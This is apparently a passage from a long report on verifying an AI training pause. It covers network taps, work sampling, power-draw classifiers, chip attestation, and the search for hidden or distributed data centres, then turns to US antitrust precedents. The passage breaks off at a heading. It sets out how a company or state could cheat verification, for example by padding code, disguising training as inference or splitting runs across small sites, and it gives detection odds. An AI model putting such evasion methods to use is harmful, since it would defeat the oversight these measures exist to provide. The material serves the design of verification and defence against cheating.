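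Network taps inside the building would reveal more. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a data centre's internal traffic could help prove that no unreported training is taking place, even within a single rack. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, argues that engineers can add taps to any AI data centre at several levels of its network.

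Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about tapping the connections between individual chips, which matter most. These connections carry around a terabyte per second, use proprietary designs and sometimes share a package with the chip, so tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the machine. Connections between servers are easier to tap but reveal less. A tap carrying 100 gigabytes per second would also fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only a random sample of the traffic. C might also encrypt the traffic, and the auditor would then need the keys.

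Checking the recordings is now a bigger problem than building the taps, since the companies Ulyssean and Amodo have both built prototypes. The auditor would have to show that the recorded instructions and data came from the program C declared and from no other, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. The taps in Cankaya and colleagues' design keep only hashes, which helps because full recordings would contain customers' conversations and much of the model.

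### Repeating a sample of the work

Suppose C records that a chip spent Tuesday morning answering customers' questions. The auditor picks one of those answers at random. C supplies the question, the model and the settings it used, and a computer that the auditor trusts repeats the calculation. If the answers match, C's model produces that answer to that question. For declared training, the auditor instead repeats the training between two checkpoints.

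This does not prove that the chip was busy all morning. If it was secretly training, C must have got the recorded answers some other way. C might list the same work twice, pad the program with useless calculations to make it seem slower, or use a small model to predict the large one's answers. Baker and colleagues suggest searching the records for duplicates, examining the code for padding, and requiring the intermediate numbers inside the model to match as well as the final answer. They think padded code is the hardest of these tricks to catch.

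The auditor also has to allow for innocent discrepancies, because the same program can give slightly different results on different chips, or even when run twice on the same chip. Baker and colleagues think companies could remove most of this variation from inference at low cost. Training is harder to check, since a company can also fabricate the record of a run. Requiring C to process its data in a verifiably random order defeats several known methods of fabrication, but it does not suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates its data during training.

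Repeating work exposes more information than any other method here, because the auditor's computer needs the model, the code and the customer's question. Baker and colleagues propose putting that computer in a building that both sides guard. C cannot rig the result because the auditor supplies and operates the machines, and C controls what leaves the building, so the auditor cannot take the model away. Ideally, only a yes or no for each check leaves the building.

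More recent designs are meant to reduce the need for hardware that both sides trust. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, operators commit to their records in advance, and several different kinds of computer rerun a random sample of the recorded work. The design also includes wiping the chips' memory. Baker and colleagues mention a related test in which the auditor fills most of a cluster's memory with random data and then asks for the data back. If the cluster returns all of it, there was no room for a secret model at that moment.

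### How many chips to check

Repeating all of C's computation would take as much computing as C originally used, so the auditor has to rely on a sample. Suppose a forbidden run occupies 1% of the chips and the auditor checks 300 at random. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on a chip outside the run, so the chance that at least one lands on a chip in the run is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

A check can also land on the run without recognising it. If it recognises the run only half the time, its chance of success falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the overall chance becomes 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. More generally:

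chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips × chance of recognition)^(number of checks)

The total number of chips does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work about as well on a million chips as on 100,000. But the calculation assumes that every chip is on the list, that the auditor chooses at random, and that the run stays on 1% of the chips. It also assumes that C cannot move the work after learning which chips the auditor has chosen. Checking records that C can no longer change is safer in this respect than inspecting a chip in person.

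The most doubtful assumption is that the checks fail independently, because a good disguise might fool every check. If the disguise has a 50% chance of defeating the method completely and otherwise does not work at all, the overall chance of detection is only about 48%, and checking more chips hardly helps. A second method that works differently would then help more than another 300 checks of the same kind.

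If 1% of checks on honest chips wrongly indicate training, 300 checks will also produce about three false positives, so a single positive result should not allow C's rivals to leave the agreement.

Sampling is well suited to enforcing a limit on large training runs but almost useless for enforcing a ban on research. If C used 1% of its chips, or 1,000 H100s, the run in the earlier example would take about 40 years, so it would pose little threat to a pause on frontier training. To finish in about four years, C would have to use 10% of its chips, and 29 perfectly reliable checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. An experiment on eight chips occupies only 0.008% of the data centre, and 300 perfect checks would have about a 2% chance of finding it.

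### Reports from the chips themselves

If the chips could reliably record their own work, the auditor would need few of these indirect methods. Baker and colleagues describe how they might do so. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. That software records what code and data the chip used, and signs each record with a secret key that is stored in the chip and that C cannot read. The chip also counts the records, so that C cannot delete one unnoticed. The auditor collects the records and compares them with C's declarations.

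A related feature, Confidential Computing, can keep the notes private. Two parties put secret data into a sealed part of a chip, and only a program that both have approved can use the data. C could put in its model and the auditor could put in its tests, without either seeing the other's. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of this feature, and the UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions in a pilot of confidential evaluations with Anthropic.

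This method would give the most exact evidence of all, but only if nobody can tamper with the chip. C has physical possession of the hardware and can spend months attacking it, and anyone who extracts the secret key can sign false reports. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and Baker and colleagues' figures imply that replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

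Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer, at least at first, to put a separate secure processor next to the AI chip and seal both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Engineers could add these devices to chips already in use, and a simple processor is easier to make secure than a fast one. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, whereas building the same security into AI chips might take three to five years.

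The hardware could also enforce a pause. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would include chips with a fixed ceiling on FLOP and chips that stop working unless an authority renews their licence. They acknowledge that not all of this is ready. Licensing would give whoever issues the licences the power to shut down a company's or a country's AI. A company that is willing to be inspected might well refuse to grant that power. Baker and colleagues would want several parties to approve any shutdown.

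### Measuring power

Power meters are much simpler, and C cannot change their readings by altering its software logs. The auditor can use them to recognise the kind of work a chip is doing or estimate how much it has done.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested whether a chip's power draw can be used to recognise the type of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's parameters.

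Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways and made another 680 recordings. They trained the classifier on some of the disguises and tested it on one they had left out. It caught the training at least 99% of the time for three of the four. But C needs only one disguise that works, and a frontier run spreads across thousands of chips. C could also hide short bursts of training in long periods of genuine inference for customers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a dedicated set of recordings for this case.

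A building's total power draw is easier to measure but also easier to fake. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, consumption jumped by tens of megawatts. Scher and Thiergart think a cheat could easily smooth out such jumps, for instance by bringing servers into the run gradually. They also expect a state would accept a 20% slower run to make training look like inference.

The proposed remedy is to let inspectors see the code briefly. They watch C run its usual customer service, confirm from the code that the workload is inference, and record the power draw and network activity. After that, they only check whether new readings match the recorded ones. To hide training, C would have to imitate that specific pattern, which is harder than looking vaguely like inference. But every major change to C's software requires another visit, and at the 2026 pace of software changes that would mean many visits.

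The auditor could not use power readings alone to distinguish inference for reinforcement learning from inference for customers, so it would still need network records or C's customer accounts.

Estimating the amount of work is difficult for a different reason. Baker and colleagues start from a simple relation:

operations performed = energy used × operations per unit of energy

The last term varies with the type of arithmetic, how much data the chip moves, its temperature and its speed. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a declared run of 10^25 FLOP. A company could claim that it needed more repetition than it did and use the extra computation for something else.

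The auditor could instead ask whether C needed so many chips for the work it declared. If an efficient company could have served the same customers with 70,000 chips, C has to explain the other 30,000. C may be using them to train a model, or it may just run its data centre inefficiently. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier help honest companies become more efficient, though rival companies in a pause would presumably dislike this.

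### What companies and hostile states would each need

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how much development each method required, assuming strong political support:

| Method | Development time | Feasibility | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Under 1 year | High | Number, type and location of chips |
| Bandwidth limits | Under 1 year in one place, under 2 in another | High | How the chips are connected |
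| Power and network patterns, with temporary access to code | Under 2 years | High | Some code at first, then only meter readings |
| Repeating a sample of work | 1–5 years | Medium | Models, code and customer data, unless a sealed facility keeps them private |
| Secure processor beside the chip | 2–5 years | Medium | Whatever the approved software reports |

These are informal estimates of the remaining work. Two years later, there are prototypes of taps and bandwidth limits and good laboratory results on power, but these are still far from a system that has withstood a serious attempt to cheat at a frontier data centre. Baker and colleagues concluded that states could probably evade the technical methods until research made substantial progress.

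Some of these tools would be excessive for American companies, which MIRI notes tend to be less adversarial than foreign states and less willing to break the law. A, B and C buy many of their chips from the same supplier and could all accept an auditor bound by confidentiality agreements. They could start with a chip count, power meters and a sample of records, and let the auditor repeat some of the work on C's own machines under supervision. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI already work under comparable restrictions. A 78% chance of detection might deter C if being caught meant large penalties, lawsuits and losing its researchers, unless C expected the secret model to give it a lasting lead.

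In a pause between the United States and China, each government would have to assume that the other could forge records, alter chips in the factory and order its engineers to keep quiet. Neither would trust data reported by chips from the other's manufacturers, and both would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors near their best models. Baker and colleagues therefore want up to six largely independent layers of evidence, three of them technical and the rest based on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence. They also point out that a cheat will exploit the weakest part of the system, so excellent power meters will help little if the chip count is wrong.

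Hostile states might also need to know more than whether chips are training. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that knowing the total FLOP of a training run, or how compute is divided between training and inference, would not be enough to rule out secret development. A government could keep to a limit on training while using an existing model to design weapons or a successor model. To rule that out, inspectors would have to know which model was running and what it was being used for, which is the information governments would be least willing to disclose.

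## Finding hidden data centres and training spread across many sites

Checks on known data centres can't detect one that C has left off its list. To rule out hidden compute, an auditor must either find undeclared data centres or account for so many of the world's chips that too few remain for a forbidden run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by MIRI staff, describes one way to do this. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitors those above 10^22. Its members would move almost all AI chips into registered buildings open to inspectors.

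### The limit of 16 H100s

Under the draft, countries must register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their connections carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over any network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would exceed the threshold by accident.

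The registration threshold of 16 H100s follows from the limits on training. In 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins, and two years to perform 10^24, the level at which the ban begins. Scher and his co-authors also decided against a lower threshold because smaller clusters are harder to find. They thought it easy to find clusters of 100,000 chips and probably easy to find 10,000, but were unsure about 1,000 and expected real difficulty below 100.

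Countries would start with the largest clusters, monitoring those above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth and those above 100 by the hundredth. An appendix allows two years for the rest, although the treaty text gives 120 days for everything. Most AI chips are in a few large sites, so the coalition could monitor the majority quickly.

### The argument for a higher limit

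One critic of the draft thought that 16 chips was far too low. The largest training runs used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and in 16-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation the training time would be:

5 × 10^26 / (16 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years

The critic pointed out that runs of this size had not yet caused a catastrophe. On this view, a limit on unregistered clusters would be strict enough if a cluster at the limit needed about 50 years to match those runs. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, the limit would be about 64 H100s.

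A co-author of the draft replied that 8-bit arithmetic would halve the time. More importantly, the draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the figure in the critic's calculation. Using 8-bit arithmetic, 64 H100s would reach that limit in about six months.

The allowance for better algorithms also looks too small. Scher and his co-authors cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about two years and a 500-fold gain takes less than six. A two-year run on 16 H100s would then match the frontier run in the critic's example. The draft would restrict research to slow these gains. If algorithms improved by only 50% a year, a 500-fold gain would take about 15 years. But progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute required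 about sevenfold by itself.

The critic's argument works better for a narrower pause. Suppose that A, B and C want to stop only runs above 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the registration threshold is again set so that an unregistered cluster would need two years to reach the limit, clusters of up to about 3,200 H100s could go unregistered. Many universities and small companies would then not have to register, but this threshold assumes that the whole run has to take place in one cluster.

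### Simulating a run over the internet

Developers already train across more than one site. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5 and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. Sites with slower connections between them can train separate copies of the model and combine them only occasionally, as Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* explains.

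The draft forbids this by counting chips that work together over any network as one cluster. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that an inspector who found a small cluster might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger network. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much a cheat could achieve with distributed training. Rahman works at MIRI, which also produced the draft.

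Rahman limited each site to the power of 16 H100s and gave it an internet connection of 100 megabits per second, far below the 25 gigabits in the draft's definition. He simulated only pre-training, which he considers the hardest part to spread out. He also gave the cheat 740 days, using a formula for the longest run worth starting:

longest useful run = 1 / (growth rate of chip performance per dollar + growth rate of algorithmic efficiency + growth rate of spending)

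If a run takes longer than this, a rival can start later with better chips, better algorithms and more money, and still finish first. At present the formula gives about four and a half months. Rahman assumed a treaty would reduce the three rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives 740 days. A pause among companies would probably leave chips and algorithms improving much faster than that, so C would have less time and need more hardware.

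The simulator then estimates how much of the computation is useful:

useful compute = operations performed × efficiency of the network × adjustment for model size

The network loses about 2–10% of its efficiency because the sites exchange updates rarely, and another 1% because they compress them. A much larger loss, 10–85%, comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different data. The last loss arises because a small site can hold only a small model. To use up the available computation, the developer has to train that model on much more data than is efficient.

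Rahman's cheapest arrangements gave these results:

| Compute reached, after network losses | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent compute for a well-sized model in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's proposed ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU notification threshold) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
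| 10^26 FLOP (threshold in California's 2025 Act) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

A violator could break the draft's ban with two sites and less than $2 million of hardware, but much larger violations quickly become wasteful. The largest network costs nearly $4 billion, but its model would be only about as good as one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute.

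Rahman thinks the last column is too pessimistic for runs that use moderately more data than is efficient, because developers often choose small models that are cheap to run. But his largest run uses about 50 times the efficient amount of data. His conclusion that such networks could produce models as capable as the current frontier seems too strong, because even before the adjustment for model size, the largest run in his table is only a fifth the size of the frontier run in the critic's example.

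### How far the simulation goes beyond experiments

Covenant-72B, the largest published run using this family of methods, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the draft's limit. Rahman took his main efficiency figures from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. With more pessimistic assumptions about compression, the useful compute of a network of 2,000 sites falls by about half.

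Some of Rahman's other assumptions also favour the cheating developer. In the simulation, it never runs out of good training data, and all its sites finish each round on time. However, the first version of the simulator assumed that updates could be compressed only 16-fold, while Covenant-72B compressed them about 146-fold with little loss of quality. Rahman is confident that distributed runs could cross the thresholds, but much less sure of the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP. The results for two sites, and perhaps for 34, are fairly close to what researchers have tried, but nobody has tried anything like 4,706 sites.

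### The limit on memory

MIRI changed its definition of a cluster because of this work. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster could stay below the computing power of 16 H100s and still hold more than three times as much memory. Each site could then train a larger model and waste less computation. Since April 2026, the draft has also covered any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory packaged with AI chips), which is the amount in 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

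The new rule reduces the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Rahman estimates that a cheater would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. MIRI announced in April that the change closed the loophole and nearly doubled the cost of cheating. But in a paper published in May, Rahman estimates the increase at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP and says that evasion remains possible.

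Even 50% may overstate the rule's effect on training runs of other sizes. In Rahman's results, the cheapest arrangements for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already comply with the memory limit, so the rule would not make them more expensive. It mainly helps with runs between those two sizes.

Rahman expects more from a chip registry and from whistleblowers. A network with thousands of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them might talk. He rates whistleblower programmes highly effective against private actors who cheat, but not against states. Whistleblowers would help enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP more than MIRI's limit of 10^24, because breaking the lower limit could take only two sites, which a handful of loyal technicians could run. Monitoring internet traffic would help very little, since each site could use less bandwidth than an ordinary American household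 has.

### Three ways to lose control of chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, ask in *How to Catch a GPU* how small a data centre can become before nobody can find it. A GPU is the kind of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. The paper divides enforcement into three tasks for inspectors: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden.

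They then sorted the measures from eight proposals under these tasks. The eight include MIRI's draft, the two long verification reports, one by Scher and Thiergart and one by Baker and colleagues, and the "Compute Pause Button" paper, which Koopmanschap helped write. Most of the proposals focus on monitored chips. Two, the Pause Button paper and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, list no measures for finding hidden sites.

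Only four of the eight set thresholds. The fourth, besides those already named, is *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. The limits on cluster speed appear here as numbers of H100s:

| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Cluster size limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Compute Pause Button | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
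| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to remain manageable as the thresholds fall. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can shut it down, and if they cannot track new chips, governments can halt production. Finding hidden chips has no comparable last resort. They think data centres that are not deliberately concealed remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and become much harder to find below that. The large clusters banned in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* are therefore roughly big enough to detect from outside, while all the licensing and monitoring limits on cluster size are well below that level.

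### Following chips from factory to owner

MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres have nothing to do with training AI and few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory through packaging and assembly to a registered site. China's chip industry is still developing, but it would need inspectors too.

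Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that counts AI chips and data centres. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It had located the data centres for 15%, though it was looking only for very large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but perhaps a million of the remaining 4.5 million chips.

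They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The missing chips probably belong to many owners, and a million in one place would be very hard to overlook. But the bound is not very reassuring, because a tenth of those chips would be enough for the frontier run in the earlier example. Scher and his co-authors also estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so some of the gaps in the records are due to smuggling, not clerical errors.

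Chips could also report where they are. Trusted servers would send a chip a coded message and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Rahman points out that many chips already in use lack the necessary features and will keep running for years.

### Searching from above

Cooling equipment is the main sign of a large data centre in satellite images. A site with 10,000 H100s produces about 10 megawatts of heat and usually has large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, though the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so large towers beside a small building stand out. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in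 a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to locate the limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that more effort, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites. They do not report how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres. If a program examined 100,000 industrial buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 1,000 buildings to rule out.

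Thermal images show waste heat, and electricity records show a load that hardly changes between day and night. Neither proves that a building contains AI chips, since aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. Combining the two with ordinary satellite images would shorten the list of possible sites, but inspectors would still have to go inside to confirm what a building contains.

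Power use will also become a weaker sign of a hidden data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts, and that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. If that continues, chips with the same total speed will need only 10 megawatts in about five and a half years.

Better algorithms also make a missed site more dangerous. With today's methods, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need almost four years for the frontier run, which is probably too slow to be worth the risk. If the compute needed for the same capability keeps falling threefold a year, the cluster could match that run in about 16 months starting a year from now, or in about five months starting in two years. Several hidden sites of this size could also share a run. Rahman found that splitting a run across sites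 is much less wasteful when each site is larger, so a dozen medium-sized sites may be a greater threat to a pause than thousands of tiny ones.

### When someone hides the building on purpose

All these limits apply to owners who are not trying to hide. An owner who is could, for example, generate electricity privately so that nothing unusual appears in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with such concealment, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult. They give no probability and say that the effects of concealment are very uncertain.

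*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the extreme case of a data centre hidden underwater. Such a site could in theory house a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would probably detect its construction, which would require a large operation at sea. Thermal cameras would be unlikely to detect the finished site unless the water was very shallow or calm, though maintenance visits might reveal it. Data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings are a more realistic worry, because their deliveries and staff attract little attention. They might be easier to spot than underwater sites once finished, but inspectors would be less likely to notice them during construction. A coalition that started watching before anyone built such sites would therefore have an advantage over one that searched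 for them afterwards.

None of these methods has a known rate of success against a determined cheat, because nobody knows how many hidden data centres the world's intelligence agencies have failed to find. For declared sites, by contrast, Kimpson and colleagues found that their power meter missed the best-disguised training about one time in seven after a day, and other researchers can repeat that test.

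### What companies could do without governments

A, B and C could use some of these methods by consent. Each could instruct its chip suppliers, server makers and landlords to give the auditor their sales records and leases. Google designs its own AI chips, so the auditor would also need records from the firms that make them. The auditor could compare purchases with the chips it had counted at declared sites. Anyone can buy satellite images and read building permits, as Epoch AI does, and the companies could pay for a similar search and for rewards to informants.

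These measures might be enough to deter a large American company. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $5 billion by Rahman's figures. C would have to hide that sum from its financial auditors and probably from its lenders, and would need suppliers and hundreds of staff to stay quiet. C could more easily use chips that belong to someone else, such as a foreign partner or a small cloud company. The consent of A, B and C does not give access to these outsiders' records, so a chip register would have to be required by law to cover everyone.

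Governments are also needed to investigate smuggling, obtain electricity records without the customer's consent, intercept communications and search a building whose owner refuses entry. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the US Senate, would pay informants who report illegal exports of AI chips. Rahman wants a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs, since an engineer who reported a secret run on legally purchased chips would get nothing under the bill.

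Between the United States and China, the final check would be a challenge inspection, in which inspectors demand access to a suspected site at short notice. MIRI's draft gives the host country 24 hours to let them in and allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. The coalition's executive council must approve each one by consensus, and because its first members would be the United States and China, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to decide, from satellite images and any intelligence from its spies, whether the refusal justified resuming training.

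## Whether safety can justify an agreement to stop: the Professional Engineers ruling

Even if A, B and C could prove to one another that they had stopped, they might still have to defend the agreement in court, where they would argue that it made the public safer. Felstead doubts that defence, mainly because of the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which a professional body made much the same argument and lost.

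### The ban on competitive bidding

The society's code of ethics forbade members to submit competitive bids. A client had to choose an engineer on reputation before discussing the fee. If they could not agree on a fee, the client could move on to another engineer, but could not compare two prices side by side. The Justice Department sued under Section 1.

The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do inferior work and endanger the public. The trial court held the ban unlawful on its face without considering how likely that was, and the Supreme Court agreed. Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition lowers prices and improves goods and services, including their safety. Defendants can therefore argue that their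 agreement promotes competition, but not that competition is bad for their industry.

The fact that bad engineering can kill people did not justify the engineers' agreement either. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, and Justice Stevens thought that an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the Sherman Act.

The Court rejected the safety defence even under the rule of reason, which is more lenient than the per se rule. A, B and C could therefore persuade a court to apply the rule of reason and still be unable to use safety, their main argument.

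The ruling has limits. Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist agreed that the ban was illegal but did not join this part of the opinion, and Blackmun wanted to leave room for ethical rules that reduce competition somewhat. The ban was also very broad, covering both simple and complicated projects and both sophisticated and inexperienced clients. The Court left the society free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Quinn (1980), in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, reassured fellow engineers that nobody had to bid, although the society could not forbid it. Similarly, B could still stop training on its own.

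### Applying the ruling to a pause

A court following *Professional Engineers* would first ask what the agreement takes away from customers. The engineers' clients couldn't compare prices, but they could still get bridges built. Customers of A, B and C would have to wait for new models, so a pause restrains trade more directly than the bidding ban did.

The court would then look at the harm the companies wanted to prevent. The engineers feared that price competition would make them cut corners, and the AI companies fear that a race will make them skimp on testing and build systems they cannot control. A, B and C would be arguing that competition itself causes the danger, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, so the better they explain why they had to stop together, the more their defence resembles the one the Court rejected.

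AI developers might have much better evidence than the engineers did, such as the attack on Hugging Face or the findings of embedded evaluators. But that evidence would not help them if the law does not recognise a safety defence.

Felstead mentions that AI might be distinguished because its risks are catastrophic and diffuse, and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The last point is also true of engineering, since most people who cross a bridge did not hire its engineer. The scale of the possible harm is a better distinction. Competition makes products safer partly because customers desert a company whose products fail. Clubic reports that Mark Zuckerberg relied on this in September when he said that consumers would never buy a dangerous product. But this works only if society can survive the failures and learn from them. If one failure could be irreversible, the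 assumption behind the ruling is much weaker.

A judge might accept this and still refuse to act on it, because the companies would be asking one trial court to decide how likely a catastrophe is when leading experts disagree widely.

### The case for automatic illegality

No court has yet ruled on an AI pause. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported the September class action. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the case as new on 8 November and mentioned no ruling.

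A plaintiff would try to avoid any debate about safety by invoking the per se rule against output restrictions. If A, B and C had agreed only to stop, a court could call the pause a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to limit competition. Holland & Knight thinks even a compelling safety justification would probably not save an agreement that a court had classified that way.

Pausing only temporarily, or for admirable reasons, would not help the companies much. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants for fees set by the city had jointly stopped taking new cases until the city paid more. They argued that better pay would mean better representation, but the Supreme Court applied the per se rule. However, the lawyers were trying to raise their own incomes, whereas an AI company could say that a pause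 would cost it money.

The companies' argument that a joint stop is too unfamiliar for the per se rule has some support, but the Court gave a similar argument little weight in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982). Doctors had agreed on maximum fees, and the Court refused to require a new justification of the per se rule for each industry that had seen little antitrust litigation. A court would probably follow *Maricopa* if it saw a pause as an ordinary output restriction in a new industry, but it would have more freedom if it saw the pause as a new kind of agreement.

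A better argument is that a pause is not an ordinary output restriction. If C stops a training run, it can use the chips to serve customers, so it may sell more answers during the pause, perhaps at lower prices. But customers lose a better model later. Antitrust law also protects competition over new products, so the argument does not make the pause lawful, but it gives a court a reason to look at the pause's effects before condemning it.

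Federal enforcers have recently been unsympathetic to agreements that reduce output for social aims. Alford (2025), then second in command of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, told a Senate committee that the department had opposed arguments defending an alleged conspiracy among asset managers. The managers were accused of lowering coal output and raising prices by effectively imposing environmental and social rules on the industry. A court could treat reduced carbon emissions and reduced AI risk much the same way.

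### Televised football and ancillary restraints

*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) is probably the companies' best Supreme Court precedent on which test applies. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, limited how many football games its members could show on television and stopped them from selling the rights separately. The Universities of Oklahoma and Georgia challenged the plan. The Court recognised that it restricted output and price, and said it would ordinarily condemn such limits without further inquiry.

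The Court nevertheless applied the rule of reason because, as Constantine Cannon's *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling* explains, sports leagues need some common rules. It extended this leniency even to television limits, which a football match does not need. A, B and C could argue that AI developers also need some common rules, such as rules for testing dangerous capabilities, and that a court should therefore examine their other agreements in full.

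But AI developers, unlike college football teams, do not need one another to make their product. The NCAA lost even though teams do, because it could not show that its television plan helped college football compete with other entertainment.

Another way to justify an agreement is the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a lawful joint activity. In the traditional example, the seller of a shop promises not to compete nearby for a few years, because the buyer would pay less, or refuse to buy, if the seller could open a rival shop across the street. The promise would be suspect by itself, but it makes the sale possible. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) discusses the doctrine in connection with research consortia, shared computing and safety initiatives.

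For a pause to qualify, A, B and C would need to be doing something together that would not work without the pause. Suppose each agrees to lend its best safety researchers to a joint project. If C instead keeps its researchers to finish its next model, it gains from the project while A and B fall behind. The companies could argue that nobody would contribute unless everyone stopped training. A court would ask whether they could prevent this more simply, for example by requiring each company to contribute a fixed number of researchers and chips. It would also ask why the pause had to cover all large training runs and last as long as it did.

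### Whether preventing a catastrophe increases output

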